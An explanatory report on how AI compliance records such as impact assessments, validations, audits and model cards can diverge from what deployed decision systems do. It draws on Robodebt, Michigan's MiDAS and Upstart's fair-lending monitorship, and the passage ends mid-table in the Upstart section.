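# When AI compliance documents and the behaviour of deployed systems disagree

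## What compliance documents record and what they leave out

Organisations that use AI to decide on loans, benefits, jobs or medical care keep *compliance documents*, which are written records meant to show that their systems meet the law and their own rules. Common forms are impact assessments, certifications, risk reports and audit opinions. These documents can disagree with a system's *deployed behaviour*, which is what it does to people once it is in use. At the student lender Earnest Operations, a written policy required staff to certify to the Compliance Officer that any new underwriting criterion (a factor in the decision on a loan) met the company's fair lending policy. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with the company, the officer never received a certificate. Earnest denies the state's allegations. Someone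 who read only the policy would have assumed that each criterion was being checked.

### From proposal to use

Compliance documents accumulate in roughly the order that a system moves from idea to use. The first is a policy, in which managers set out what staff must do. A policy doesn't describe any particular system or show whether staff follow it.

The impact assessment is usually the first document about the system itself. Canada's federal government publishes the scoring for its version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The department that wants the system fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before production. The risk answers add up to at most 169 points, and a project's percentage of that maximum places it in one of four impact levels.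 The level determines how much review and human involvement the department must provide. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of their 77 available points, the risk score falls by 15%. For example, a project with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III (high impact). If it also earns 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II.

All of this depends on the department's own description. An official who does not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. In the mitigation part, that option earns the least credit, but in the risk part it makes an unknown hazard count as a small one. The Secretariat foresaw some of these problems. The second round of answers is meant to confirm that the assessment matches the system as built, and departments must update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes.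 The directive behind the tool also requires them to test the system and monitor its outcomes. But the form that a department completes before launch cannot show how many applicants the system later refuses wrongly.

*Model validation*, in which specialists test whether a model performs as expected, comes closer to recording how a system behaves. US banking regulators rewrote their advice on validation in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides the work into a review of the model's design, a comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing monitoring. A bank that did all this well would know a good deal about whether its model predicts defaults, but it might still know little about who gets turned down. The regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so validators can truthfully call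 a model sound without having compared its decisions for Black and white applicants. That comparison falls under fair lending law.

The regulators also excluded simple arithmetic, fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, and generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from the guidance. A bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before its validators finish, with extra controls in the meantime. The guidance is advice, so a bank that departs from it will not face criticism for that alone.

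Under the same guidance, internal auditors generally do not repeat the validation. They judge whether the bank's risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies. This check is useful and should catch a missing certificate, but an auditor can give a clean opinion without re-running the model on a single applicant. Outside audits vary more. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) points out that vendors can negotiate which data and metrics the auditor sees and what the auditor may publish. The word "audited" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows those terms. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments with projects at Level II or above must publish an outside peer review, or a plain-language summary of one, before production.

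Someone then signs the file. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive*, a set of draft amendments, names a senior civil servant, the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme, as responsible for completing and releasing the impact assessment. A signature gives the public someone to hold to account, but it adds no facts about the system. A signatory who relies on the file also approves any errors the assessors and validators made.

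For a model on general release, the nearest equivalent is the *system card*, in which the developer reports its tests and safeguards. Model cards are an older, related format. Developers of the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, their rules for when such a model needs more safeguards or must stay unreleased. Unlike most impact assessments, cards contain real test results, but these only show how the model performed when it was tested. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a hypothetical model card that reports a 3% hallucination rate, the rate at which a model makes things up, and still shows 3% after the rate in production has climbed to 9%. The paper does not consider this a defect, because model cards were designed to inform readers, not to block a launch.

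### Three kinds of evidence

Compliance documents mix evidence of very different strength. Some of it is the organisation's own account of its rules, its plans and who is responsible. Some of it is test results, which show what the system did on data or tasks that somebody chose in advance. Evidence of what the deployed version did to actual applicants or patients is usually the scarcest. Getting it requires a *behavioural check*, which measures what the system decides, shows or does, rather than reviewing how people describe it.

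Compliance documents can be written honestly and the deployed system can still behave badly, for fairly ordinary reasons. The reviewers may have checked something else, like the validators who measure how well a model predicts default and never look at refusals by race. The system's use may also have changed since it was approved. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes how a system can keep its approval, its documentation and its place on the risk register while its practical role shifts. Staff begin to defer to a tool that managers brought in as decision support, and the human review becomes a formality. A team takes a model adopted for summarising documents and uses it to rank them. A provider releases a routine update, and nobody reopens the approval because the paperwork still refers to the original version. Erpenbach offers these as patterns, without documented cases, but they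 are plausible.

Incentives can also keep the gap open. Burnat and Davidson model a vendor whose customers will buy an AI system only if it reaches a minimum level of auditability, *t*, which covers documentation and access for checking. The vendor also chooses how much mitigation, *e*, to pay for, which lowers the probability of harm from a starting risk *θ* to *θ* − *e*. After the purchase, the customer chooses a level of monitoring, *m*. Usable evidence then arises with probability 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*), where α and β set how much auditability and monitoring each contribute. Without evidence, the regulator cannot penalise the vendor. Auditability beyond the minimum costs money and raises the chance of a penalty, so the vendor supplies only the minimum. A customer who would find it expensive to switch vendors gains little from discovering a fault and so monitors less, which makes evidence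 less likely and leads the vendor to mitigate less.

In the worked example, the starting risk is 0.6. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the probability of harm is 0.37. Low switching costs reduce it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audit rights reduces it to zero. The vendor's auditability is the same in all three settings. The model therefore shows that documents of the same standard can accompany very different amounts of harm, even when everyone acts rationally and nobody lies. It is not evidence of how much harm occurs in practice, because Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and left out competition between vendors and the effects of reputation over time, either of which might push a real vendor to do more.

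It is hard to find out whether organisations check how their systems behave after deployment. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) coded 480 incidents from a public database of AI failures, covering 2020 to 2026. Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators revealed 456 of them (95%), and the organisations' own monitoring detected the other 24. For 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the continuing monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

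Those figures come from coding that relied heavily on keywords in public reports, so a company that monitored in private would look the same as one that did not monitor at all. Problems that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom reach a public database, and the sample begins four years before the EU adopted the Act. The study counted 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant under the monitoring provision, against 5.3% of the others. This contrast, the study's most striking, is partly circular because the classification depended in part on how an incident came to light. The study still supports the more modest finding that outsiders usually find the failures that become public, and that public reports rarely show whether anyone inside the company was looking.

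### False positives, base rates and the adverse impact ratio

Test results and measurements of deployed behaviour can mislead even when the numbers are accurate. In a hypothetical example, a benefits office runs a fraud-detection model on 10,000 claims from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Honest claims flagged (false positives) | 495 | 990 |
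| All claims flagged | 585 | 1,080 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 85% | 92% |
| Claims paid without a flag | 94.15% | 89.2% |

A *false positive* is a person or case that the system wrongly flags, here an honest claim. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that are flagged. It is 5% in group A (495 of 9,900) and 10% in group B. The *base rate* is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, 1% in both groups. In group A the model catches 90% of fraud and clears 95% of honest claims, but 85% of its flags are wrong because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. If the developer had tested the model on a sample in which 20% of claims were fraudulent, only 18% of the flags would have been wrong, with the same error rates. A test report giving that figure would be accurate, but a caseworker who relied on it would greatly overestimate how many of the flagged claims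 in group A were fraudulent.

The *adverse impact ratio* is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's rate. It is used to look for *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral rule or model unintentionally disadvantages a protected group. US hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) contain the best-known threshold, the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the favourable outcome is a claim paid without a flag, group B's ratio is 89.2 divided by 94.15, or 0.95. The fraud model is well above the threshold, although an honest person in group B is twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A. When nearly everybody gets the favourable outcome, the ratio stays close to 1 even if one group is flagged much more often, so the choice of measure can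 decide whether a system passes.

The four-fifths rule may lose its official standing in hiring. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that no final rule had been issued and that the projected effective date was January 2027. It also quoted the commission's view that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change.

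### Three meanings of "passed"

When people say that a system passed its review, they may mean quite different things:

1. *An accurate pass.* People checked the system, and the record of what they found is true.
2. *A pass on a faulty record.* Somebody approved the system on the strength of a record that was wrong or incomplete.
3. *An unperformed control.* The organisation put a check in writing and nobody carried it out. Earnest's certificates belong here, if the state's account is right.

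Many of the famous scandals in automated decision-making involve a faulty record or a control that nobody carried out. They show that organisations skip steps and approve things they have not properly examined, but not that honest compliance fails. Showing that would require a case where a system was correctly recorded as passing its checks and harm still followed.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), the organisational sociologists Bromley and Powell draw a similar distinction. In a gap between policy and practice, staff do not do what the policy requires, as when a control is never performed. In a gap between means and ends, staff follow the policy but the goal still goes unmet, as when harm occurs after an accurate pass. Bromley and Powell consider the second gap more prevalent and consequential, and think researchers have tended to overlook it. Their argument concerns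 organisations in general and does not settle the question for AI, but it is a reason not to conclude from the scandals alone that a system with an accurate pass is safe.

The remedies differ too. Managers or regulators who discover that a control was never performed can enforce the existing rule. If the record is faulty, someone independent should check its facts. Neither step helps much when the system did pass and the record is accurate. In that case, the reviewers need a different test.

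Classifying real cases takes some judgement, mostly in deciding between an accurate pass and a faulty record. It helps to ask what the reviewers had to establish. If they were asked whether a model predicts default, and answered correctly, the pass is accurate even if the model treats applicants unevenly. The record is faulty if they were asked whether the model treats applicants fairly and the file left out the refusals. A record can also be faulty without anyone lying, as when a Canadian official who does not know the answer to a risk question follows the instructions and picks the lowest score, leaving the senior official who signs with an incomplete record.

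## Welfare debt and fraud systems approved on the agency's own account

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. A Cabinet committee had approved the scheme, and it continued after the national ombudsman investigated it in 2017. During some of the same years, Michigan accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud through a computer system called MiDAS, and most of the accusations were wrong. In both places, the errors became obvious once somebody reworked individual cases.

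### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax data on people's pay came as yearly totals. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had compared the two for years. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that this produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk and could ask employers for pay records. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 interventions, which it made affordable by moving the work online and leaving recipients to find the records themselves.

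According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the process had five steps:

1. The department took a recipient's employment income for the year from tax office data.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the recipient had reported for each fortnight.
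4. Where the average was higher, it invited the recipient to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If the recipient failed to do so, it demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. The year's A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the department would infer that the person had hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they truthfully reported nothing. If an income of A$1,000 would have reduced the benefit by, say, A$400, the false debt would be 13 × A$400, or A$5,200. At first the system also automatically added a 10% recovery fee if the person did not reply, which would bring the total to A$5,720. Averaging understates income in the working fortnights by just as much, but this does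 not reduce the false debt because the person drew no benefit then.

The system averaged income over the period of employment shown in the tax data, so the example assumes that the employer had reported a full year. A complainant whom Glenn calls Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit, but the tax data showed her in the job for the whole financial year. The averaging contributed to a debt of A$5,874.53. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times, and a debt collector demanded the full amount before a reassessment reduced it to zero. Another complainant, Mr S, had worked irregular shifts as a security guard. He accepted the tax office's figure online because the yearly total was correct, without realising that the system would average it. His debt of A$3,777.43 was also reduced to zero.

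In five of Glenn's cases, including these two, reassessment cut debts totalling about A$16,200 to about A$1,200. People who complain are not a fair sample of everyone with a debt, but averaging assumed stable earnings, which was wrong for nearly all recipients who worked. According to ANU Reporter, Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University later found in government data that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings.

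### Approval without any mention of averaging

In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, to find out how this had happened. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* sets out the commission's findings. Before Robodebt, officials had rarely averaged income, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated by averaging without such evidence might not be consistent with the legislation.

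Human Services ran its own behavioural check that year, comparing averaged debts with manually calculated ones. Just over 95% differed. Some of the differences may have been small or in the recipient's favour, so the figure does not measure how much the scheme would overcharge people. It was still a clear warning that averaging could not replace the ordinary calculation, but work on the proposal sped up.

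Social Services objected to the plan in January 2015. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its draft brief for the minister, Scott Morrison. The brief he signed in February still stated that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March contained no explicit reference to averaging and included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio in that year's budget. People took the answer to a checklist question about whether legislation was required as a sign that lawyers had cleared the plan, and the committee approved it on the basis of these faulty documents.

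Human Services ran a pilot with 2,600 recipients in May and June 2015. About 60% did not respond, far more than officials had assumed in the budget. Since non-response led to averaging, the result meant that averaging would be routine. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but it did not go forward. Officials later publicly defended averaging as a "last resort", but from 2017–18 to 2019–20 they used it in between 52% and 66% of debts.

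### The Ombudsman's review

The online system went into full operation in September 2016, and complaints soon followed. After investigating, Glenn concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" (Human Services). When a recipient did not reply, that information was a total for the whole period of employment. In such cases, including Ms H's, the debt was accurate only in the sense that the system had divided the total correctly.

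About 20% of the people who received a letter explained the discrepancy and ended up with no debt. Critics had called this an error rate. Glenn rejected the label, partly because the older manual process had produced a similar proportion. He was right that it was not an error rate, but the true rate could have been much higher, because the 20% leaves out anyone who never saw the letter or could not find old payslips. Those people kept their averaged debt whether or not it was correct.

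Glenn's office asked Human Services whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, and the department said it had not. Glenn said it therefore could not tell how many debts were wrong or by how much. He suggested that it test "a sizeable sample", including people who had not replied. His own evidence came from complaints, meetings, briefings and departmental documents, and he left this decisive test to the department whose calculations were in dispute.

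The documents he received were also incomplete. Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not mention the legal advice from 2014. They then obtained a new opinion, from one of the lawyers who had worked on the 2014 advice, that supported averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission considered this opinion wrong and thought that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice, the department at first held back the 2014 advice. It sent both opinions on 1 March, after the Ombudsman's staff had seen the brief that Morrison signed and had asked again. The department included a false explanation that Human Services had adjusted the process to meet the earlier concerns.

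In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a former general manager at Human Services, for intentionally misleading Social Services officers during the preparation of the Cabinet submission. It found that the other four people referred by the Royal Commission, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

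The National Anti-Corruption Commission takes Glenn to have found that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation, but the Royal Commission faulted him for not examining whether it was. His report included, as an appendix, a letter from the head of Social Services giving an assurance that the scheme met legislative requirements. According to the Attorney-General's Department, that official had made no inquiries to check that this was true. Both departments later cited the Ombudsman's report, including the assurance from Social Services, in defence of the scheme.

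On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn published, Professor Terry Carney of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside one person's debt because averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. Human Services did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so the department could accept the ruling in that case and keep averaging everyone else's income. The Ombudsman seems not to have known about the ruling.

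The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reviewed whether the departments had acted on the eight recommendations of 2017 and reported significant progress. The Ombudsman had removed a section on legality from an earlier draft after the head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". Before the report came out in April, her department had received draft advice from the government's own solicitors that a woman challenging her debt in the Federal Court had good prospects of winning.

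### The end of Robodebt and what it cost

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages that November. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020.

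The New Daily (2023) reports that the settlement was A$1.2 billion and that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The debts totalled more than the government collected. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

Officials had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion up to 2021–22. The Royal Commission estimated the actual savings at A$406 million, against costs of A$971 million to set up, run and wind back the scheme, a net loss of about A$565 million. The Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide. Besides the departments, it criticised the Ombudsman's office, the tribunal and the privacy regulator, none of which had really hindered the scheme. *Revealed* (Canberra Daily, 2026) reports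 that by the spring of 2026 the Attorney-General had told parliament that all investigations arising from the Royal Commission were complete.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, for new unemployment claims in October 2013. MiDAS flagged suspicious cases and also decided them, a step that can be left to an investigator. According to Government Technology, it made fraud findings without human backup until 7 August 2015, on cases going back as far as 2007. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to operate without human oversight.

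State law gave an accused person 30 days to appeal a fraud finding, Michigan Public (2016) reported, after which the state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from the person's wages or tax refunds. But Michigan's Auditor General found that many people had never received a notice. Only 8% of the findings that were appealed were upheld. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this did not prove that most of the system's findings were wrong, but it was a good reason to examine the uncontested ones.

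In 2016, Michigan's unemployment agency worked with the US Department of Labor to review fraud findings from MiDAS, its automated system. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the reviewed findings were wrong. Michigan Building Trades (2017) reports that the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases it reviewed.

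Like the 85% in the hypothetical benefits office, this 93% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false positive rate. A screening rule with that many wrong flags may be tolerable if an investigator examines each case before anyone is penalized, but Michigan had removed that review.

The 93% error rate applies to only 22,427 of the 53,633 cases. These appear to have been mainly cases that MiDAS decided alone, since the agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period when MiDAS ran without human backup. Government Technology reported a lower, though still significant, error rate for about 28,000 other findings in which staff had some part. In August 2017, the agency announced the results of a wider review of more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and promised refunds of US$20.8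 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Human involvement seems to have reduced errors without making the findings reliable, although staff may also have handled different kinds of case.

A reversal meant that the agency could no longer support the accusation of fraud, though some of these claimants may still have received too much money through an honest mistake. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) explained some of its reversals. In 5% of those, it had found no overpayment in the original case, and it acknowledged that a finding of fraud requires an overpayment. At that point it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases, partly because it had never collected any of the penalty in many of the others.

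Claimants went to court in 2015. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that, at a later hearing, a state lawyer disclosed that the agency had also used MiDAS to search older claims for fraud, going back another six years. The claimants' lawyer, Jennifer Lord, worried that some of these people would have no remedy. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and later awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a US$78 million contract to replace the system.

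### Reviewing the process instead of the decisions

The people who reviewed Robodebt mostly worked from accounts of how it operated. The Cabinet committee had a written proposal, Glenn had the business rules and the department's briefings, and the 2019 follow-up covered progress on his recommendations. None of these reviews required anyone to recalculate a random sample of debts from payslips. Michigan fits this pattern less well because there was hardly any review for such accounts to distort. Its main failure was that the agency let the system's findings stand for years before rechecking them.

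When people decided cases again, they found the errors. A comparison inside Human Services revealed them in 2014, before the scheme began. The Australian tribunal, the appeals in Michigan and the Michigan agency's own re-examination revealed them later. When most decisions are wrong, reviewing a few dozen cases is enough to show it. Ordinary operations revealed much less because both agencies treated silence as confirmation, so their records did not distinguish a person who never opened the letter from one who owed the money and had nothing to say.

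Neither case is mainly about machine learning, though. Robodebt relied on division that any clerk could do, and from July 2015 staff applied the same approach by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies before the online system took over. The Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. That probably explains the scale of the harm, but the rule was wrong regardless of how many people it affected. Arithmetic this simple would fall outside the US banking regulators' guidance on model validation. In Michigan, much of the damage came from notices that never arrived and from the decision to treat a flag as a finding of fraud. Both cases are therefore a poor basis for generalising about models that learn patterns from data, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check.

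Recalculating a sample of debts might not have stopped Robodebt. It would have shown that the amounts were wrong, but the scheme was also unlawful, a problem government lawyers had raised in 2014. Human Services already had its own comparison and went ahead. Officials then kept the legal advice from people who could have acted on it. A behavioural check achieves little when only people under pressure to deliver the savings see the result.

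The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions, including their fairness and their effects on people. It also proposed that officials be legally required to help the Ombudsman, and that proposals sent to Cabinet ministers include legal advice on whether they need new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the recommendations on the budget process and on dealings with the Ombudsman were in force.

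## Lending models that passed one fairness test and failed another

Anyone with a claimant's payslips could show that a Robodebt calculation was wrong. A refused loan is harder to check, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Reviewers therefore test lending models for discrimination by comparing groups of applicants, and a model can do well on one comparison and badly on another. This happened to Upstart, a Californian company whose software decides personal loan applications for partner banks. In 2019 a federal regulator published results in which Upstart's model showed no disparities that needed further analysis. In 2021 an independent monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants.

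### The no-action letter and the 2019 results

Upstart launched its platform in 2014. Its machine-learning model uses information about applicants' education and work as well as their credit scores and income, which the company says helps it approve people with short credit histories. In September 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. Bureau staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The Bureau added that it was not endorsing Upstart's variables or methods.

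In return, Upstart agreed to a compliance plan under which it would test its model and report the results. The plan remained private, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports by Relman Colfax, the law firm that later became Upstart's monitor. In its public application for the letter, Upstart compared its average interest rate of 16.7% with an average of 23.4% under a hypothetical traditional model. Everyone in that sample had taken an Upstart loan, so the comparison probably favoured Upstart. The application gave no breakdown by race. Upstart said it had tested for disparate impact and found nothing unlawful, but it gave those results to the Bureau in confidence.

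The CFPB published some of the later findings in August 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had again compared its model with a hypothetical one that used ordinary application and credit-file data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower. Approvals were 23% to 29% higher in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. It approved applicants with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, about twice as often.

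The plan's fairness test first compared the disparities produced by Upstart's model with those produced by the traditional model. If Upstart's were larger, the next step was to check whether people from different groups with the same predicted risk actually defaulted at the same rate. Upstart reported no disparities that required further analysis under the plan. The Bureau said that the figures came from Upstart and that it had not replicated the simulations.

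If Upstart's figures were right, its model did pass the test, but the test was fairly easy because a disparity counted against the model only if it was worse than the one traditional lending would have produced. Relman Colfax objected to using traditional models as a benchmark for fairness because traditional credit scores also show large racial disparities.

### More approvals for everyone, and nearly the same ratio

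Some invented numbers show how little such a comparison may reveal about the gap between groups.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 28% | 0.70 |
| New model | 50% | 36% | 0.72 |

Under the new model, approvals rise by 25% for white applicants and 29% for Black applicants. An analyst who compares the two models can truthfully report that both groups gain and that the ratio of Black to white approval rates has improved. An analyst who examines only the new model finds a ratio of 0.72, well below the four-fifths threshold. The gap between the two rates has also grown, from 12 to 14 percentage points.

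The 2019 figures limit how far Upstart's approval ratio could have differed from the traditional model's. If approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every group, the ratio between any two groups changed by a factor of at most 1.29 ÷ 1.23, or about 5%. If the traditional model's ratio was 0.70, Upstart's was between 0.67 and 0.73. Upstart's could have reached 0.90 only if the traditional model's was already about 0.86. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from the published results about whether the remaining gap was large. The results did suggest that Black applicants were better off with Upstart's model, which matters a good deal to someone who would otherwise have no loan.

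### The Howard and NYU quotes

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*, which tried to isolate the effect of an applicant's college on loan quotes. According to Relman Colfax, the group asked Upstart's website for quotes on a US$30,000 loan to refinance student debt. It changed only the college, and the applicant was always a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree and the same job status, income and savings. Over the life of the loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University (NYU). A graduate of New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more than the NYU graduate.

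Upstart disputed the findings. The group had made 26 requests over two and a half months, using one person's credit report. Upstart said that both the report and its model had changed during that time, and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. It also said that the supposed Howard graduate had received a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants, and that no two real applicants would match on all of the model's more than 1,500 variables. The group replied that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period its study covered, and Relman Colfax did not take a side.

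Even by Upstart's account, about half of the difference remained, or roughly $1,750 if the changes affected the Howard and NYU quotes as much as the others. This is decent evidence that a borrower's college could affect the price of a loan. But a paired-application test that uses one borrower's credit file can't show how Black applicants fared overall.

Upstart explained in more detail how its model used education when it answered questions from a group of US senators. The model sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students. More than 95% of historically Black colleges landed in the bottom half. Upstart then dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes instead, adjusting the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. If graduates of such a college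 earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

The monitor tested only the revised model and did not measure the effect of the revision, so its findings can't settle the argument about the quotes.

### No close proxies for race, but a ratio below 0.90

In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as monitor. The agreement set the monitorship to end two years after the first periodic report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Upstart gave the monitor access to its data and let it publish findings, which few lenders have done.

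Relman Colfax followed the three steps that US courts use to assess disparate impact. The first is to check whether a model disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. If it does, the lender must show that the model meets a legitimate business need. Even then, the model may be unlawful if a *less discriminatory alternative* exists, meaning another model that meets the same need with a smaller gap between groups.

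Relman Colfax's second report (2021) has the main results for the first step. Upstart's model estimates how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early. A pricing program turns the estimate into an interest rate, and Upstart refuses the applicant if that rate is above every eligible lender's maximum. The monitor ran this process for people who applied in the first quarter of 2021 and met the basic criteria of at least one partner bank, using the same loan amount and term for everyone. Personal lenders usually do not know their applicants' race, so the monitor used estimates of race based on surnames and addresses.

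The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Hispanic and Asian applicants had higher approval rates than white applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was also below 0.90 in the third quarter of 2021 and in figures Upstart supplied for early 2022.

The monitor chose 0.90, a stricter threshold than four-fifths, partly because a developer can fairly easily build an alternative to an automated model and measure its effects. The public reports leave out the exact ratio, so readers cannot tell whether Upstart would have met the four-fifths rule. New York City's hiring-audit law requires employers to publish this kind of ratio for automated hiring tools.

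Relman Colfax stressed that the disparity did not prove a violation, and said it often found similar disparities in other lenders' models. Upstart's internal results for early 2021 also showed a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants, but the company maintained that its tests had never identified unlawful discrimination. The ratio and the company's claim are consistent, because a low ratio is only the start of the legal inquiry. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

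Separately, the monitor looked for *close proxies*, variables that help to predict default solely or largely because they are correlated with race. Using such a variable in a lending model can count as intentional discrimination. The monitor built a simpler model to test how well Upstart's inputs predicted race, and no single input appeared to be a meaningful predictor. But machine-learning models also combine inputs internally, and the monitor could not examine those combinations, so it could not rule out proxies altogether.

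A lending model can use no proxies for race and still have a low adverse impact ratio. Suppose that a long credit history predicts repayment equally well for white and Black applicants, but 60% of white applicants have one and only 45% of Black applicants do. A lender that approves everyone with a long history, and no one else, is using a real sign of creditworthiness, but its adverse impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75.

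### The search for an alternative

To find a less discriminatory alternative, the monitor's technical team trained many versions of Upstart's model, using different settings and combinations of the existing variables. It measured each version's accuracy and the gap between groups, and rejected versions that created a serious new disparity for another group or failed ordinary validation. It was hard to decide how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up.

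Relman Colfax's third report (2022) proposed an answer based on what it called the *uncertainty interval*. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score that covers both default and early repayment, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, Upstart splits past loans into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this for each part, then averages the scores. Another set of loans would give a slightly different average. With five parts, the monitor put the standard error of the average at 10 points, meaning a new average would have about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the original.

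The monitor reasoned that when Upstart deployed its model, it accepted that the error might be anywhere in that range. An alternative whose average error fell within the same range should therefore be good enough for the business. The monitor could have used a 95% interval of 20 points, but chose the narrower one because it was easier to defend.

Two of the alternatives received most attention. The table shows their expected effects compared with the existing model.

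| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point interval | Yes | No |
| Change in loans taken up | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

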